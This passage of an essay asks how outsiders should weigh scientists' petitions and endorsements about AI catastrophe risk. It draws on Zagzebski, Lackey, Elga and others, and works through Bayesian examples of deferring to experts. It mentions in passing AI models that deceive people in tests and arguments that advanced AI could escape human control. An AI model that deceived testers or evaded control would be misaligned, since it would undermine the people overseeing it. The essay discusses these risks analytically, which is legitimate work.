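Eminent signatories are not always independent. In February 2020, 27 prominent scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning theories that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. One of them, Peter Daszak, had not disclosed his links to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of those theories, and the journal did not catch the omission before publication. Ioannidis complained later that year that petitions hardly ever disclose conflicts of interest, whereas journals require authors to do so.

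### Which features helped?

These disputes are famous cases rather than a random sample of petitions, so we can't use them to estimate how often signatories are right in general. They do show which features of a petition are worth checking.

Counting signatures or doctorates did not help identify the more reliable statement. The Oregon Petition had more signatories with PhDs than the Durban Declaration had signatories in total. Each list had thousands of qualified people, so someone who saw only the lists would have had no good reason to trust one more than the other.

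Signatures from relevant experts were more informative, provided outsiders also knew how many experts had not signed. The 39 climatologists on the Oregon Petition might have been a tenth of the profession or a thousandth. The 118 signatures from IPCC contributors are better evidence because they came from a known group of 619 people, who could have signed statements on either side.

The exact wording of what people signed also matters. A scientist could accept that humans are warming the planet, doubt that the result will be catastrophic, and honestly sign the Oregon Petition. Counting that signature as a rejection of human-caused warming would be a mistake. The Durban Declaration made a much more specific claim, that HIV causes AIDS.

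The most important difference was whether strong evidence existed apart from the signatures. By 2000, researchers had studied HIV for seventeen years, and the 5,000 Durban signatories were mostly reporting the results of that work. Their list was reliable because the research was, and the case that HIV causes AIDS would have been just as strong without their signatures.

### How AI risk differs

Climate science had measurements and a long published record. As Anderegg and colleagues point out, physicists understood the greenhouse effect long before anyone published a study detecting human influence on the climate. Temperatures then kept rising, and researchers could compare them with earlier predictions.

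An AI catastrophe has not happened, so researchers have nothing comparable to measure. They can study warning signs, such as models that deceive people in tests, but they disagree about how much these reveal about far more capable systems.

The methods that worked for climate science would also work less well for AI risk. Someone can study clouds or ocean currents for decades without a strong view on whether humans are warming the planet, so a ranking of climate researchers by publications includes many who entered the field for reasons unrelated to that question. AI safety researchers are more likely to have chosen their field because they were already worried about AI, so if 97% of papers about AI catastrophe took the danger seriously, that would mostly reflect who chooses to write them.

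The climate figures concern whether humans are causing global warming, and none of the studies counted how many scientists expect a catastrophe. Published experiments would let an outsider check a petition about how existing AI models behave, but not one about extinction.

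## Should an outsider rely on endorsements or judge the arguments?

No experiment can settle whether a petition about human extinction is right, but outsiders can read the arguments behind it. Suppose a reader studies an argument that advanced AI systems would escape human control and finds it weak, then learns that many specialists accept it. She could adopt their view, weigh it alongside her own, or keep her own because other specialists reject the argument.

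### Adopting the specialists' view

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that someone who recognises an authority on a question should let the authority's belief replace her own reasons. Philosophers call this preemption. According to Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, the justification is the person's own careful judgement that her beliefs will hold up better if she follows the authority than if she works things out alone. Zagzebski explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017) that the replaced reasons still count on questions outside the authority's scope.

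The best-known argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from Joseph Raz, is about accuracy. If an authority is right 80% of the time and the reader 60%, she can match the authority by always following it, but she will usually do worse if she sometimes overrules it. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) describes experiments that Zagzebski uses to illustrate this. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green only about 75% of the time, so they are right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

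Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, offers what may be a better argument. An expert has usually considered everything a layperson knows about the subject. If the layperson adds her own evidence to the expert's conclusion, she counts it twice, and she probably weighs it less well than the expert did. Grundmann limits the argument to cases where she has no reason to think that:

- she knows something relevant that the expert doesn't;
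- the expert is relying on matters outside their field;
- equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

A forecast of AI catastrophe often won't meet any of the three conditions, though a claim about how a training method works might meet them all. A reader who runs a power grid knows things about emergencies that most AI researchers don't. The forecast also depends on politics and economics. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament still disagreed after four months of discussion, and Grundmann accepts that a layperson can sometimes reject one expert's judgement because others in the field disagree. So even this defence of preemption doesn't require the reader to believe whichever specialists she happened to hear from.

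Preemption wouldn't necessarily make her very worried, either. If the specialists accept the argument but put the risk at 3%, she should put it at 3% too.

### Weighing it with everything else

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions with all our other evidence, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. Kelly calls a similar position on disagreement between equals the Total Evidence View (*Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, 2010).

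Lackey's main objection to preemption is that it leaves people unable to reject absurd claims. If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, a follower who has set aside all her other reasons has no grounds left to object. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can make someone stop regarding its source as an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey answers that the patient can notice the claim is outrageous only by weighing it against what she already knows.

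Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails, but adds that true claims can also seem outrageous. If someone lengthened a rope around the equator by 12 metres, it could hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. Most people expect almost no gap. Many outsiders find the idea that AI could end humanity similarly absurd, but their reaction is weak evidence that the idea is false, for the same reason.

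Lackey also thinks we can do better by following an authority except when we are certain it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this helps only if we are right more than half the time when we overrule the authority. Worsnip notes that people tend to be overconfident in their own judgement, so the cruder rule of always deferring may work better in practice. He also finds Lackey's objections weaker when we defer to a broad consensus rather than a single expert. Specialists have no such consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and preemption provides no way to weigh two authorities who contradict each other.

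An adviser should also be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying on a colleague's word without having seen the tests. Lackey thinks she shouldn't flatly assert the diagnosis, because she couldn't respond to a challenge. A signatory who can't answer a reader's objection to an argument is in a similar position. However, the diagnosis is just as likely to be true when the oncologist repeats it as when her colleague made it. Lackey suggests judging advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen, but a researcher who does both well can still be wrong about AI.

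### Keeping to one's own assessment

If experts disagree, the reader has to use her own judgement to decide which of them to trust, so she might as well use it to assess the argument. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) provides a way to tell when assessing the argument herself is reasonable.

Elga starts with complete deference. Let H be a claim, P the reader's probabilities and P′ the adviser's. She treats the adviser as an expert, in Elga's sense, if she adopts whatever probability the adviser gives:

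P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

She treats the adviser as a guru if she adopts the probability the adviser would give after learning her extra information, X:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

For example, a weather forecaster might put the chance of rain at 5% without knowing that someone is seeding the clouds. The person seeding them should believe what the forecaster would say if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, if a specialist estimated the risk from an AI system before its developer cancelled the safety tests, a reader who knows about the cancellation should ask what the specialist would say if they knew too.

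Elga thinks people rarely deserve complete deference. Anyone would stop trusting a forecaster who predicted a rain of aubergines.

An adviser is a reader's peer if the reader thinks the two of them are equally likely to be right when they disagree. Elga argues that the reader should then give both opinions equal weight. Suppose two friends judge a long series of horse races, and one assumes that she is right in 70% of their disagreements. She will eventually conclude that she is the better judge, without checking any results. If 99 peers independently reach one answer and the reader reaches another, their answer should far outweigh hers.

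This seems to require people to give up their opinions on every controversial subject. Elga answers that people have fewer peers than it appears. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions, so neither has to regard the other as a peer on abortion.

The reader could say the same about AI specialists. If she thinks they are wrong about whether AI systems will have goals, whether laboratory tests reveal much and whether companies would notice trouble in time, she has a reason to discount their opinion of this argument too. But she needs considered views on those questions first, and she may have none if she has read only one argument. Two groups can also dismiss each other this way indefinitely, so it helps to check whether either was right about a related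 question that has since been settled. In the 2022 tournament, for instance, the AI specialists predicted how fast AI would improve more accurately than the superforecasters did, though that is only weak evidence about which group is right about extinction.

Kelly objects that equal weight ignores whether someone has assessed the evidence correctly. A reader who has correctly spotted a bad argument shouldn't have to move halfway toward the view of people who missed the flaw. But a reader who has misunderstood a good argument will also believe they have spotted a flaw.

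Worsnip reports Michael Huemer's argument that a layperson should suspend judgement on questions the experts haven't managed to settle, because she is even less likely to settle them herself. This is a good reason not to be confident, but she may still need a probability, and it can't be 50% for every disputed catastrophe. Suspending judgement could mean keeping a range of estimates in mind, such as the range for extinction from the median superforecaster's 0.38% to the median AI specialist's 3%.

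### Screening off

An argument screens off an endorsement if someone who knows how good the argument is learns nothing more about the claim from the endorsement. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist. In a second example, two people explain their reasons for surprising claims about physics, so the listener can judge the explanations rather than rely on the speakers' authority.

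Suppose that 60% of true claims have strong arguments, compared with 20% of false ones. Specialists judge claims only by their arguments, endorsing 90% of those with strong arguments and 10% of those with weak ones. They endorse 58% of the true claims (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 26% of the false ones (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). For someone who can't judge the argument, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. But someone who knows that the argument is weak should expect an endorsement 10% of the time whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1.

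The reader who finds the argument weak is probably somewhere in between. This table assumes that she starts at 5% and that her mistakes are unrelated to the specialists'.

| How often she judges arguments correctly | After she finds this one weak | After she learns that specialists endorse the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 5% | 10.5% |
| 70% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 5% |
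| 100% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Preemption is right in the first row, where her own impression is worthless, and self-reliance is right in the last. Weighing everything gives the right answer in all four rows, as long as she knows how good a judge she is. If she is right 90% of the time, her verdict and the specialists' cancel out.

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, argues against the reverse principle, that a judgement screens off the evidence behind it. The principle fails in this example too, because a reader who is right 70% of the time should lower her probability for the claim from 10.5% to 8.3% after finding the argument weak, even though she already knows what the specialists concluded.

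Endorsements are more informative if the specialists have unpublished evidence. Suppose private experiments lead specialists to endorse 30% of the true claims that have weak public arguments and 10% of the false ones. Even someone who judges public arguments perfectly should then triple her odds that such a claim is true when specialists endorse it, which raises her probability from 2.6% to 7.3%.

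### What does an endorsement rest on?

The simplest way to find out is to ask the specialists which argument convinced them and whether they have seen anything that outsiders haven't. Employees of AI companies may be unable to describe unpublished results, but they can often say that such results exist. Surveying the same employees before and after they gain access to an unreleased model would be more informative. If many become more worried, they have probably seen something relevant.

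The reader can also test her own assessment by writing down her main objection and looking for specialists' replies to it. If they have a good answer that she hadn't thought of, she never fully assessed the argument and should give their endorsement more weight. She should give it less weight if several of them have no answer.

Skill in judging arguments is harder to observe. Researchers could test it by giving specialists and outsiders competing arguments about how an AI experiment will turn out and seeing which group picks the correct side more often. If the specialists did much better, they would deserve some deference even on arguments that an outsider thought she understood.

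She should also check whether the specialists accept this argument, since experts can share a conclusion while rejecting one another's reasons. In an example from *False Majorities*, two-thirds of experts accept a conclusion, but two-thirds also reject each of the two arguments for it. A reader who finds one of those arguments weak agrees with most of the experts about that argument.

### Deferring to whole worldviews

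List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, shows that a reader who believes whatever most experts believe on each question can end up with contradictory beliefs, even if she requires a large majority. For example, the claims might be that AI will surpass people by 2050, that companies will release it without reliable controls, and that uncontrolled AI of this kind would cause a catastrophe. If three experts each reject a different claim and a fourth accepts all three, each claim has 75% support, but 75% of the experts also deny that all three are true.

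To rule this out for a set of k claims that can't all be true, the required majority must exceed (k − 1)/k. Here k is 4, counting the denial, so the majority must exceed 75%. With ten such claims it must exceed 90%, and experts rarely agree that much about AI.

Averaging probabilities can cause a similar problem. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. One expert gives 90% to the first step and 90% to the second if the first happens, so the overall risk is 81%. Another gives 10% to each, so the risk is 1%. If a reader averages their estimates for each step, she gets 50% for both and an overall risk of 25%. If she averages their overall estimates, she gets 41%. Averaging the overall estimates makes more sense if she thinks each expert is equally likely to be right about the whole subject, because the first step happening would then be strong evidence that the second will too.

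This is an argument for deferring to a few whole worldviews and giving each a weight. Deferring this way also helps with practical decisions. An expert who puts the risk at 90% may think most current safety research is useless, and a donor who adopted only the 90% figure might fund that research.

But a worldview can combine good judgements with bad ones. A researcher may understand neural networks well and governments poorly, in which case the reader should adopt only part of the researcher's worldview. She can do that consistently by asking how the researcher's overall estimate would change if someone better informed supplied the judgements about governments. She must also decide how much weight to give each worldview, because five researchers who share one shouldn't automatically get five times the weight of a single researcher with a different one.

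### From fifty endorsements to one estimate

Suppose a reader initially gives a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Fifty researchers endorse the claim, and she gives each endorsement a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If she treats the endorsements as independent, she multiplies her odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, which raises her probability to 86%.

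She then learns that the fifty belong to two clusters, each with its own shared sources. She gives the first cluster a combined ratio of 2 and the second 1.5. She also adds a cluster of dissenting researchers with a ratio of 0.6. Her odds are now 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 / 19 = 1.8/19, or a probability of about 8.7%.

All these inputs are illustrative. This table shows what happens when she changes them.

| Assumptions | Result |
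|---|---|
| Fifty independent endorsements at 1.1 each | 86% |
| The same, but at 1.05 each | 38% |
| Fifty endorsements at 1.1, worth only ten independent ones | 12% |
| Fifty independent endorsements at 1.1 and fifty independent dissents at 0.9 | 3% |
| Three clusters at 2, 1.5 and 0.6 | 8.7% |
| Three clusters, with the first at 4 | 16% |
| The two endorsing clusters, without the dissenters | 14% |
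| Three clusters, starting from 1% | 1.8% |
| Three clusters, starting from 20% | 31% |

Whether she treats the endorsements as independent matters most, because it makes the difference between 86% and 8.7%. Treating them as independent also greatly magnifies small errors, since she repeats any mistake in the ratio fifty times.

Once she has grouped the endorsements, the starting odds matter most. Doubling them has the same effect as doubling one of the ratios, but she is likely to be much less sure of the starting odds. Raising the starting probability from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 25.

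Her starting point also has to exclude the opinions she is about to count. If she took the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, she has already used researchers' opinions once, and some of the fifty may have been among the respondents. She could also double count when she includes her own verdict on the argument. A ratio of 0.75 for that verdict lowers the result from 8.7% to 6.6%, but if she found the argument weak because she had read the dissenters' objections, part of that 0.75 is already counted in their 0.6.

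### From belief to action

A catastrophe with a probability of 8.7% probably won't happen, but it may still justify precautions. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. At 8.7%, the measure is worth having if the catastrophe would be at least 115 times as bad as the cost of the measure. At 5%, the catastrophe would have to be at least 200 times as bad, and at 1.8%, about 560 times. Someone who thinks human extinction would be thousands of times worse than the cost should support the measure at all three probabilities, so she may not need to choose between them before acting.

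An outsider deciding whether to support a measure to reduce AI risk needs to know whether it would work. If the measure is as likely to increase the risk by a tenth, perhaps by shifting development to less careful companies, as to reduce it by a tenth, its expected effect is zero however high the risk is. An endorsement of the measure by people who have studied similar ones would be evidence about whether it works, but an endorsement of the claim that AI is dangerous is not.

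Technical expertise helps less with the remaining question of how to weigh a small chance of disaster against losses that are certain. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva warns that positions presented as expert opinion often include values from outside the expert's field. Worsnip notes that philosophers disagree about whether people should defer to anyone on purely moral questions. A reader could therefore accept the specialists' probability and still reject the policy they endorsed, because she gives more weight to the losses it would impose on people now.
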